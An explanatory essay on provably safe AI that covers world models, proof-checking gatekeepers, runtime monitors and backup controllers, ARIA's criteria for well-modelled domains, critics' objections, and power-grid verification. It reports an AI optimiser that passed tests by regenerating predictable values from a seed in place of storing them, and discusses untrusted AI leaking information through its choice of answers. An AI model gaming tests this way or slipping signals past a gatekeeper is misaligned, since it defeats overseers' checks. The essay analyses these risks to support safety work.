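# Limiting Provably Safe AI to Power Grids, Logistics and Other Well-Modelled Domains

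## What a safety guarantee for AI is measured against

Provably safe AI, also called guaranteed safe AI, is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system may act on the world only after a program has checked a mathematical proof that the action is safe. The proof is about a mathematical model of the world, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. Critics think that no good enough model exists for most of what people want from AI. Some supporters have responded by limiting the approach to domains such as power grids, logistics and clinical trial design, which people already manage with mathematical models. The value of this narrower approach depends on how reliable those models are and how much useful work they cover.

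The usual alternative to proof is testing, but testing alone becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even. Catastrophic failures of an airliner have to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours is around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers meet this requirement by understanding the design well enough to argue, with support from tests, that it contains few or no faults, but nobody understands the inside of a large neural network that well.

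### The three parts, and one action passing through them

One way around this obstacle is to leave the AI opaque and prove things about what it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the terms commonly used for this approach, and its design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its environment. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, given the world model. Together they form a gatekeeper between an untrusted AI and the world.

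In the formal definition, the world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI will observe and the next state. The specification assigns each pair of policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

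In an invented example, an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second straight at a wall 60 metres away. The world model consists of ordinary mechanics and the fact that full braking slows the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. The specification is that the car never touches the wall. The AI first proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second over the next second. That would leave the car 39 metres from the wall at 22 metres per second, and its stopping distance could be as long as 22²/(2 × 6), or about 40.3 metres. The command can't be proved safe, so the gatekeeper blocks it. The AI then proposes to hold its speed, which would leave the car 40 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of at most 33.3 metres. This command can be proved safe, so the gatekeeper lets it through to the engine, and the procedure repeats a second later.

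Here the proof is a line of arithmetic. For a real system it may be enormous, and finding it may be the hardest part of the scheme. Checking it is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, so people need to trust the checker but don't have to understand the AI or the proof. The AI can even supply the proof, since a bad one will fail the check.

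### The condition attached to every proof

The verifier's guarantee always has the form "if the real system behaves as model M allows, controller C keeps it in the safe set S." In the probabilistic version, the system leaves S with probability at most p. For the car, C is the AI together with its gatekeeper, S is every combination of distance and speed from which the car can still stop, and M is the car's mechanics, including the figure for its brakes.

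The proof does not show whether M is true. If the road is wet, full braking might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. The car that was allowed to hold its speed then needs 50 metres to stop but has only 40. It hits the wall at about 9 metres per second, even though every line of the proof is correct. The cause is a model error, which is a difference between the world model and the real system.

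More mathematics does not remove the difficulty, because, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for software, a claim about what a model leaves out cannot follow from reasoning inside that model. Engineers can add the missing detail, but then the same doubt applies to the larger model. They can test the system in the real world, but many of the conditions that matter are too rare, too expensive or too dangerous to stage. The world also changes, sometimes because of the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

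Model error is a bigger worry with a capable AI than with an ordinary controller, because the AI searches for whatever scores best, and that can be a solution that works only in the model. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimiser that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns the value saved under a given key. Its program achieved about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it never stored the values it was given. The test values were predictable, so the program kept only a seed, a short starting number from which it regenerated them on demand. The program would also have passed a proof-based check that made the same assumptions. A gatekeeper's model therefore has to be right beyond the situations that engineers usually meet.

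A safety guarantee can include the probability that its model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that makes one decision a minute, using a model with a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong each time, the bound is about 87 per cent after a day and a little over a third after a week. The value of ε has to come from measurement or judgement, since no proof supplies it.

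*Epistemic Traps* (2026), a more theoretical paper, criticises the design mainly because a policy can pass the verifier under a wrong model and still be catastrophic in practice. It proposes a stricter definition, under which a system is safe only if none of the behaviours that persist in the long run is unsafe. The criticism is right about what a proof can do, but less fair to the whole proposal, which also asks for uncertainty in the model and for checks during operation. It is also hard to see how anyone would verify the stricter condition without a trusted description of the real environment, which is what the wrong model failed to provide.

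### How a model can be imprecise and still sound

A world model has to include everything the real system could do, but it does not have to predict what the system will do. A model loose enough to meet this requirement is called a sound over-approximation, and anything true of all the behaviours in it is also true of the real system.

The statement that full braking slows the car by exactly 7 metres per second every second is precise but almost certainly false. The statement that it slows the car by somewhere between 3 and 9, depending on the road, is vaguer, but if that range covers every road the car will meet, a proof that works for the whole range works for the car. Dalrymple and colleagues state the requirement as a relation between a detailed description and a coarse one. If the detailed system takes a step and the result is described coarsely, that result must be among those the coarse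 model permits from the coarse description of the same starting point.

The range from 3 to 9 has no probabilities attached. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The model specifies what may happen, and the verifier must account for every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. A model of a pedestrian can allow movement in any direction up to some top speed, without having to explain why people cross roads.

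Soundness is therefore different from accuracy, and the usual measures of a good model do not capture it. A model may forecast correctly on 999 days out of a thousand and exclude the one event that causes the accident, and a sound model may forecast very poorly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors also enter through observation, memory, planning and execution.

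A looser guarantee requires more caution. If the wall is 60 metres away and there is one second between checks, a car with guaranteed braking of 6 metres per second squared can travel at just over 21 metres per second. If the engineers will vouch only for 3, the limit falls to about 16. If they will vouch only for 0.1, it falls to a little over 3, a jogging pace. All of these guarantees are valid, and so is a guarantee of no braking at all, but that one is useless because the car could never move. Much of the dispute over provably safe AI is about where a given domain falls on this scale.

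### Watching for model error, and having somewhere to go

Because the world model may be wrong even if built carefully, Dalrymple and colleagues add protection during operation. A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with what the world model permits. If the two disagree, a simpler, better-understood backup controller takes over from the AI and brings the system to a safe state, because simply switching the AI off is often dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

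Engineers had built systems of this general kind well before the present debate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an F-16 flying over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted main controller here was the pilot, but the method is the same whatever the main controller is. It appeals for AI because the safety check does not get harder as the main controller gets more complicated.

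A backup controller is useful only if it takes over early enough. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states in which a system satisfies its safety limits now from the smaller set from which it can keep satisfying them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The main controller may therefore take an action only if the backup can still recover the system afterwards.

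*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) turned this rule into an exact procedure for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. At each step, the main controller proposes a single command. A second controller builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a permanently safe state, such as parked at the roadside. A checking module then runs the plan through the system model under every disturbance the model includes. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

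The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan and only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one. Neither controller has to be trustworthy. Even the backup can be a neural network, because the module checks each of its plans before use. In one demonstration, neural networks steered fifteen F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew without the checks, but with the checks all fifteen crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

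This theorem, like every other, depends on an accurate system model. Mehmood and colleagues state this assumption and observe that conventional control theory makes it too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees are invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model, and they recommend nondeterministic models as a remedy. The monitor helps with the remaining error if that error becomes detectable in time. On the wet road it might not, because the tyres' grip becomes apparent when the car brakes, and by then the stored plan may already be too short.

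A monitor also depends on knowing the present state of things, since, as Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model." They divide a world model into how things work and what is where at the moment, and they consider the second part harder to secure when it comes from machine learning. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. For more than five seconds beforehand, its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and never settled on where she was heading, so even a perfect model of how objects move would not have helped.

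### The objection from open-ended domains

This is respectable engineering for controlling a car on a track or an aircraft in empty sky. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is much more ambitious. Its sample applications include a household robot, a medical adviser whose world model is a model of the human body, and an agent that stabilises the climate.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the design doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should have to prove each sequence harmless to humans. Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body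 does.

It isn't clear that over-approximation helps in such cases. A sound model of what an unfamiliar DNA sequence does in the body has to include every effect that biologists cannot rule out, and for most sequences some of those effects will be harmful, so the gatekeeper would refuse nearly everything. Economies pose a further problem because people respond to what they expect others, including the AI, to do. A sound model would have to allow for a panic after almost any action, and even after no action, so no one could prove that a specification forbidding panics would be met. Similarly, if the model of a chatbot's user allows any reaction, no advice is provably harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

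Proponents of guaranteed safe AI have two answers to the charge that the world is too chaotic to model. The first is that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would be impossible in such a world. This seems to prove less than they need, because it suggests that a good model could exist somewhere, perhaps inside the AI, but leaves open whether people could write it down and audit it. The second is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them on paper. That is true and a real advantage, but the assumptions can still be false. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour guarding AI with simpler trusted components, call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

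The more persuasive reply is to accept that chatbots and the human body are out of reach, and to ask for guarantees only where the science is settled, the dynamics are not chaotic, and individual choices either do not matter or average out. For example, nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle, but the total demand of a million households is predictable. Supporters of this position usually mention power grids, supply chains and research processes. It is compatible with the original paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers can write adequate models by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, as for aircraft controllers, but that this may be impossible for human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

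Narrowing can also mean changing the task. Dalrymple and colleagues include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets. Proving this is much easier than proving general harmlessness. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track, so that it would not need sophisticated AI perception. Both changes make a proof feasible by removing what is hard to model, but they also make the system somewhat less useful.

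Krentsel and colleagues hold that nobody can generally certify a model of an open and changing world, but they make an exception for explicitly bounded cases such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. A model of that circuit can list every possible pair of inputs, so the model is not in doubt and the proof covers them all. However, the proof covers only the arithmetic; heat, timing and power consumption would each need a model of their own. A power grid is harder to model than the adder but easier than the human body. Its physics is well understood, but its behaviour also depends on weather, ageing equipment and customers, and grid models have already been wrong in North America and Iberia. A domain therefore needs to pass definite tests before anyone relies on a proof about it, and a British funding call of 2024 set some out.

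## Tests for a suitable domain in a 2024 British funding call

In August 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, invited companies and researchers to try out guaranteed safe AI in real industries. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), is part of a £59 million programme of the same name, whose founding thesis Dalrymple wrote. Other teams in the programme were to develop the modelling language and the AI that produces proofs, and the applicants had to find somewhere to use them. ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using the result in a critical cyber-physical system. Its seven published criteria for suitable domains are the most explicit statement of what the restriction to well-modelled domains involves.

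### What the seven criteria exclude

Two of the criteria concern the model itself. One is that the domain must be "known in principle", meaning that its main difficulty cannot be an unsolved scientific problem. ARIA's warning signs are that scientists lack a solid consensus about a substantial part of the predictive model, or that they struggle to observe the phenomenon in enough detail. A domain may still be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts" or, less desirably, because the computation is slow. A national railway is difficult in this acceptable way, but the effect of an unfamiliar DNA sequence on the body is hard to predict because the biology is not yet understood, which faster computers would not fix.

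A domain must also be "predictable in principle", which ARIA explains as not being swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions. This excludes systems that obey known laws but magnify small errors. For example, if the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an error of a tenth of a degree in today's temperature grows to more than three degrees after ten days, and the forecaster must halve the initial error to gain two more useful days. A sound over-approximation of such a system is easy to write down, but it soon includes every kind of weather the season permits, and a gatekeeper that must allow for all of it will approve very little.

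The scalability criterion requires a problem to come in small and large versions, so that researchers can start with a network of a few nodes and work up. Someone must also be handling the large versions already, by approximate or costly methods, because ARIA wants an existing baseline for numerical comparison. That excludes tasks nobody yet performs, such as the climate-stabilising agent that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine. A baseline also has a benefit that the call does not mention, which is that an operator who has used a mathematical model for years has a record of when it was wrong.

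Because proofs are expensive, two criteria limit them to uses that could justify the cost. First, unreliability must be what currently keeps AI out of the domain. A film recommender does not qualify, because viewers put up with bad suggestions. Second, successful deployment must be worth billions of pounds in total. The driverless shuttle on its isolated track might be easy to prove safe, but it would probably fail this test. The remaining criterion requires applicants to have data without systemic bias, a reason to think that language models trained on internet text will not introduce any, or a plan for dealing with it. A hospital triage tool based on past treatment records would need such a plan, because doctors may have undertreated some groups of patients.

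These requirements can conflict. If a domain has settled science, a working baseline and billions of pounds at stake, engineers have probably spent decades improving it, and AI may have little left to improve. The criteria also omit how people will react to what the AI does and whether the system has a safe state that a backup controller can reach, both of which matter for a guarantee. A hospital, for example, cannot stop treating its patients the way a train can stop on the track.

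### Human behaviour in large numbers

In her own account of which domains fit, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, addresses the second omission. Like ARIA, she asks for settled science and an absence of chaos, but she also wants people's choices to be predictable in aggregate, through something like the law of large numbers. She thinks R&D processes, grids and supply chains fit well, but rules out chatbots because natural language is so open that she sees no tractable way to specify safety formally.

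The law of large numbers makes total electricity demand predictable only if households vary almost independently. Suppose that a household's electricity use at a given moment typically differs from its expected value by 100 per cent. If a million such households vary independently, their total typically differs from the forecast by only 0.1 per cent, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of their number. If any two households instead have a correlation of just 0.01, the error in the total levels off at about 10 per cent as households are added. A cold evening can cause such a correlation, as can a price signal that reaches every electric car charger at once. Forecasters can include the weather in their model, but a gatekeeper also has to allow for correlations that the AI creates, for instance by sending the price signal.

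A model can also bound human behaviour instead of averaging it. The top-speed bound for pedestrians would also let a warehouse robot stay slow enough near workers, because the danger is a collision and human bodies have physical limits. No comparable limit applies to what a reader might do with a chatbot's answer, so Ammann's exclusion of chatbots seems right even if her condition is stricter than it needs to be.

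### Applying the criteria to the call's own list

ARIA listed twenty areas it was exploring and said the final set would depend on the applications. It was therefore not claiming that the listed areas met the criteria, and several would have trouble meeting them.

Real-time power dispatch, which means adjusting generation to match demand, passes most clearly. The physics is known, operators already do the job, and a serious mistake can cut off power to millions of people. Control of railway signals, water systems and chemical plants looks similar. But the energy entry also includes planning transmission capacity years ahead, which depends on future prices and government policy as well as physics. It includes keeping network models up to date as households install solar panels, which is awkward for a programme of guarantees because a proof about a grid assumes the network model is up to date.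 The criteria evidently have to be applied to individual tasks, because some tasks in an industry can pass while others fail.

Epidemiology has a good basic theory of how infections spread, but many infections go unobserved, which is one of ARIA's warning signs. Small differences in the rate of spread also compound. If each case leads to 1.1 new ones, ten rounds of infection multiply the number of new cases by about 2.6, and if each leads to 1.3, by nearly 14. People also change their behaviour when they hear the forecast, and because they do so together, their reactions do not average out. A model that allowed for all this could still help a health ministry compare interventions, which is the decision support ARIA had in mind, but a guarantee that cases will stay below a useful limit is much harder to imagine.

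Weather prediction easily meets the tests for settled physics and an existing baseline, but beyond a certain number of days it fails the test of predictability. Climate averages are less sensitive to today's exact conditions, but they depend on future emissions and on feedbacks that scientists still dispute. Forecasting also fits the gatekeeper design poorly, because the gatekeeper checks actions and an AI that only forecasts takes no actions to block. Someone might prove that a ship's route or a reservoir's water level stays safe under every forecast within a stated range, but that is a different task from predicting the weather.

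Long-term R&D planning fails almost by definition, because research is work on problems that nobody has solved. Ammann's inclusion of R&D processes makes more sense if she means organising the work, such as scheduling staff and laboratory equipment. Personalised education is harder to justify. The call proposes designing each pupil's curriculum from Bayesian assessments, which update an estimate of what the pupil knows after each answer. But each curriculum is for one child, so individual differences don't average out, and the science of learning is far less settled than the physics of a power line. A verifier could confirm that no pupil starts algebra before passing arithmetic, but not that the pupil will learn algebra.

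ARIA wrote the list before it had reviewed any applications, and a funder has good reason to consider many industries. But if the agency's own examples include tasks that fail its tests, the number of industries on the list is a poor measure of how widely the approach can be applied, and the criteria are a better guide.

### Dickson's objections

In these criteria, the funder also concedes much of what critics of guaranteed safe AI had said. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has proved anything comparably strong about a machine at work in the physical world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but the proof did not cover the rest of the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer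 that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40.

Dickson then argues that the threats that most worry AI safety researchers are too complicated to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell simulated 20 minutes of a deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. Even with a perfect model, the starting data would be missing. Researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but doubts that it will overcome these modelling and measurement problems before it is superhuman, which would be too late.

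Another objection is that even if a safety proof is valid for a machine as designed, the buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine they receive has the same circuits and no hidden back door. The user of an online chatbot cannot even see the machine. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection. Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also have to trust the hardware.

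Most of these points support the restriction. A grid controller does not need a map of anyone's brain, and its operator already owns and inspects the equipment. Dickson's first objection still applies, because a proof about a grid is a proof about a model of the grid. But Dickson allows that guarantees might be possible for rough approximations over short periods, and in a well-modelled domain that may be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. A controller that must renew its approval every few minutes needs a model that is sound for those minutes and for the fallback that follows.

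The two sides disagree more sharply about DNA, but partly because they have different proposals in mind. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both attack the idea of proving that a sequence is harmless. Steve Omohundro says that he and Max Tegmark never meant this. They assumed that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and that the synthesiser would provably make nothing else, so the board would have to judge which sequences are harmless.

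Ammann defends the more ambitious idea that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people, and she argues that they would not have to simulate a whole body to do it. They could pair each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus would be safe in this respect. Because the test is a sound over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. Dickson mentions a danger that the test would not cover, which is DNA that someone inserts directly into a human cell with gene-editing tools. Such DNA does not need a viral protein to get in.

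### Easy domains and hard dangers

Limiting the approach to well-understood domains raises the question of how it relates to the dangers of advanced AI. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe guaranteed safe AI as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing for its importance. He adds that the two claims often come from different people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), for example, make a very strong claim of importance in *Provably safe systems*, calling their approach the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities.

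Ammann replies that nobody should regard the approach as a complete solution. She expects its main strategic value to come from securing critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage that criminals or rogue AI systems could do. She also thinks that one general method for building gatekeepers could produce many narrow applications, which together would provide broad coverage. Both arguments are reasonable, but they justify a smaller claim than Tegmark and Omohundro's, because a gatekeeper on the grid does not constrain the same AI model when somebody uses it elsewhere without one.

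Ammann also has in mind AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to, because they could understand and exploit human psychology. Since she doubts that anyone can model individual behaviour well, this looks like the inconsistency that Hatfield-Dodds describes. Her solution is to restrict what the AI can communicate, so that no such model is needed. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can either give that answer or refuse, and its choice conveys at most one bit of information. But practical problems rarely have only one correct answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, an AI that picks one can convey ten bits, and it can do so again the next day. Ammann would accept a limit on this leakage where uniqueness is unachievable. Closed domains therefore have some relevance to dangerous AI, because people could use it there without conversing with it.

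Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the method will work even there. He calls it risible to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful, and describes the whole programme as vaporware, a product announced but never delivered. Omohundro's example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, shows what can go wrong. The answer is always 0, but a simple program that tracks only ranges doesn't account for both terms being the same x. It subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest, and the smallest from the largest, and reports a range from −1 to 1. In a long calculation, such errors can accumulate until the bound is useless.

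One remedy is to divide the range into pieces. Using ten pieces narrows the program's answer to between −0.1 and 0.1. But six variables with ten pieces each produce a million combinations to check, and a large grid has thousands of variables. Omohundro points out that better methods track how the variables are related, and he expects advanced AI provers to find much tighter bounds. Whether they can do so at full scale is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between domains.

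### A bet on a lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists proposed projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that no one would attempt this, or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he was recommending the projects, not predicting them.

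Under the terms of the bet, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking and made at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the attackers may study it in advance. Goldhaber wins if such a lock is made in time and credible experts have tried and failed to pick it by the end of 2027. The bettors named an arbiter, who will probably be needed because it is hard to define picking exactly. One reader asked about an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and cuts of adjustable depth. Omohundro would defeat it by separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that probing the first reveals nothing about the second.

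Goldhaber did not concede the bet but later put the chance of winning it below 10 per cent, because no relevant project joining software to a physical device had started in the previous six months. Goldhaber remained unsure how much AI might speed up such a project. At the agreed odds the break-even chance is about 9 per cent, so the bet had gone from attractive to roughly fair at best. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

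If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, that will be evidence about the movement's pace and priorities, but much weaker evidence about what is possible. The lock is also an odd proxy for a power grid. It is far simpler, with a few moving parts and well-known mechanics, but it must resist an intelligent attacker who looks for whatever the model left out, while a grid controller mostly faces weather and failing equipment. If the AI behind the gatekeeper is untrustworthy, though, the grid has an attacker too, which makes the comparison closer.

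Goldhaber also thinks that "vaporware" is unfair. Hatfield-Dodds used the word less than a year after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, and ARIA and others were funding projects that should serve as tests. ARIA's call offered £5.4 million for a first phase in which about ten teams would receive an average of about £540,000 each to run pilots lasting 12 to 15 months. The *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunication networks as examples of the sectors ARIA sought.

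The call funded both product developers and organisations that might use the products. The developers had to write models and specifications by hand or find existing ones, arrange them into test problems of increasing difficulty, gather data or simulators, and work out a credible route to deployment. They would get the programme's AI tools only in a second phase, which ARIA later dropped in its original form. The pilots could therefore test whether people can write a useful model of a domain and whether its operators want a gatekeeper, but they were not designed to deliver a working gatekeeper.

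## Proving that an AI controller keeps a power grid within limits

Real-time power dispatch is the task on ARIA's list that most clearly passes the agency's tests. A grid operator has to match electricity supply to demand from moment to moment, because the lines store almost no energy. The operator also has to keep the voltage at every customer's connection near its nominal value, or equipment may fail, and keep the current in each line low enough that the line doesn't overheat. The frequency of the alternating current, 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, can drift only slightly before generators start disconnecting to avoid damage.

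AC optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages and power flows within limits. The calculation is slow on large grids, so some researchers train neural networks to imitate its answers. Others train AI to run batteries and heat pumps directly. In a gatekeeper design, these systems are the untrusted AI, the operator's limits are the safety specification, and the world model is a set of equations that engineers have used for decades.

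### The power-flow equations

A grid model consists of nodes, which engineers call buses, joined by lines. By Ohm's law, the current through a line equals the voltage difference between its ends multiplied by the line's admittance, a measure of how easily it conducts. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current that generators and customers feed into a bus must equal the current that leaves along its lines. Power is voltage times current, so for each bus k:

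pₖ + j·qₖ = vₖ · (Σₘ Yₖₘ vₘ)*

Here v is voltage, Y holds the admittances, j is the square root of −1 and the star marks a complex conjugate. The active power p does useful work. The reactive power q moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors. It does no net work but affects the voltage. The operator enters the powers at each bus, solves for the voltages and uses them to calculate the flow on every line.

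The main reason to trust the equations is that nobody disputes the two laws. Customers also enter the model only as a p and a q at each bus, and a range of possible demand is enough for a proof. The numbers in Y are less certain because they depend on the length and type of each cable and on which switches are open, and somebody has to keep records of these up to date.

Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* that the equations may also have no solution, one or several for given powers. They assume that the grid settles at the solution near its nominal voltage, where voltages are high and currents low. This is normally true, but a proof that relies on it fails if the real grid settles at a different one.

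### A battery at the end of a line

Suppose a single line supplies a street with some houses and a large battery. The source voltage is 1.0, in units where 1.0 is the nominal value, and the specification is that the street's voltage never falls below 0.95. The line's resistance R and its reactance X (the opposition from its magnetic field) are both 0.05. If the street draws active power P and reactive power Q, the voltage drops along the line by about RP + XQ.

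Let Q be 0.2. The reactive part then uses 0.01 of the permitted drop of 0.05, which leaves 0.04 for the active part, so P may be at most 0.8. If the AI proposes charging the battery while electricity is cheap, the gatekeeper can allow only the power that the houses are certain not to use. If they draw at most 0.6, the battery can charge at 0.2. If they might draw 0.7, the limit is 0.1, and if they might draw 0.8, the battery may not charge at all. These limits depend on the most the houses might draw, so they apply even on evenings when the houses use very little.

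Now suppose the records are wrong and R is really 0.06. If the houses draw 0.6 and the battery charges at the approved 0.2, the drop is 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.058. The voltage falls to 0.942, which is outside the street's limits even though the proof was valid.

There is a less obvious model error in this example, because RP + XQ is itself an approximation. Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, give the fuller relation between the voltages at the two ends of a line:

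V₂² = V₁² − 2(RP + XQ) + (R² + X²)I²

In this version, I is the current, and P and Q are the powers entering the line, including the line's own losses. With R at exactly 0.05, a house load of 0.6 and the battery charging at 0.2, the full equation gives a voltage of about 0.947. An unsafe action therefore passed the check based on the simple formula, even though every number in the formula was right. The formula is a good approximation, but its error is on the unsafe side, so it is not a sound over-approximation.

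With the full equation, the battery may charge at only about 0.14. If the engineers also allow for an R anywhere between 0.05 and 0.06, the limit falls to about 0.02, a tenth of what the simple model permitted. If smart meters showed that the houses would draw at most 0.5 over the next few minutes, the limit would rise to about 0.12. In a domain with settled physics, much of a guarantee's value therefore depends on how well the operator knows the cables and the load.

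### What happens between steady states

The power-flow equations have no time variable, so they describe where a grid settles after a change but not how it gets there. That is usually good enough for dispatch, which typically adjusts generators every few minutes.

The power-flow equations aren't enough when a power station suddenly fails, because they might have acceptable solutions before and after the failure while the real grid collapses in between. The remaining generators briefly cover the shortfall with energy from their spinning rotors, which slow down, so the frequency falls. The initial rate is f × ΔP / (2H), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the system's capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which the rotors' energy could supply that capacity. On a 50 Hz grid with an H of 5 seconds, losing 5 per cent of the supply makes the frequency fall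 by 0.25 Hz per second. If solar panels replace half of the spinning machines, the rate doubles. If the grid disconnects customers at 49 Hz, the automatic response has four seconds to act in the first case and two in the second.

Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose software reacts within thousandths of a second. To model inverters, engineers need to know how each manufacturer has programmed them, and wrong inverter data has been one cause of grid model failures in practice. Learned models of this fast behaviour do not yet offer much of a guarantee. *A Unified Mamba–MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts inverter transients and attaches an error range to each prediction. How often the true value falls within that range has been measured but not proven,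 because the data come from overlapping stretches of time, which breaks the assumptions of the usual theorem.

Grids are therefore well modelled mainly for steady-state dispatch. Almost all the work on proving AI safe for grids also deals with steady states.

### Verifying a neural network in advance

One way to get a guarantee is to prove, before using a neural network, that its outputs respect the grid's limits for every load pattern in a given range. Testing cannot do this because the range contains infinitely many patterns. Researchers instead look for the worst violation the network could cause, or an upper bound on it.

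Most of these neural networks consist of units that output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A mixed-integer program uses a variable that must be 0 or 1 to represent whether each unit is active, and searches for the loads that produce the largest violation of the grid's limits. The answer is exact, but if n units could be either active or inactive, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the products of voltage and current in the power-flow equations make the search even harder.

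Relaxation methods are faster but less exact. They replace each unit with two straight lines that bound its output from above and below. If the sum entering a unit lies between −1 and 1, the upper line runs from an output of 0 at −1 to an output of 1 at 1, so it allows an output of 0.5 when the sum is 0, although the real output is 0. The ceiling is always valid, but the slack accumulates from layer to layer, much as it did in Omohundro's x − x example. The remedy is also similar. If the verifier treats sums below 0 and above 0 separately, the unit is a straight line in each half and the slack disappears, but the verifier must check two cases instead of one.

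Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied these methods to standard test grids with between 57 and 793 buses. They let each load vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. Their voltage networks, which predict the voltage at every bus, had three hidden layers of 100 to 250 units. For half of the networks, they added the relaxation's ceiling on the violation to the training objective, to make the networks easy to verify as well as accurate. After training, they ran a tighter verifier that repeatedly tested whether the violation could exceed a threshold, and raised or lowered the threshold depending on the result. If the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last ceiling it had proved.

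The table gives their results for voltage, as the distance by which it could go outside its limits, in units of the nominal voltage.

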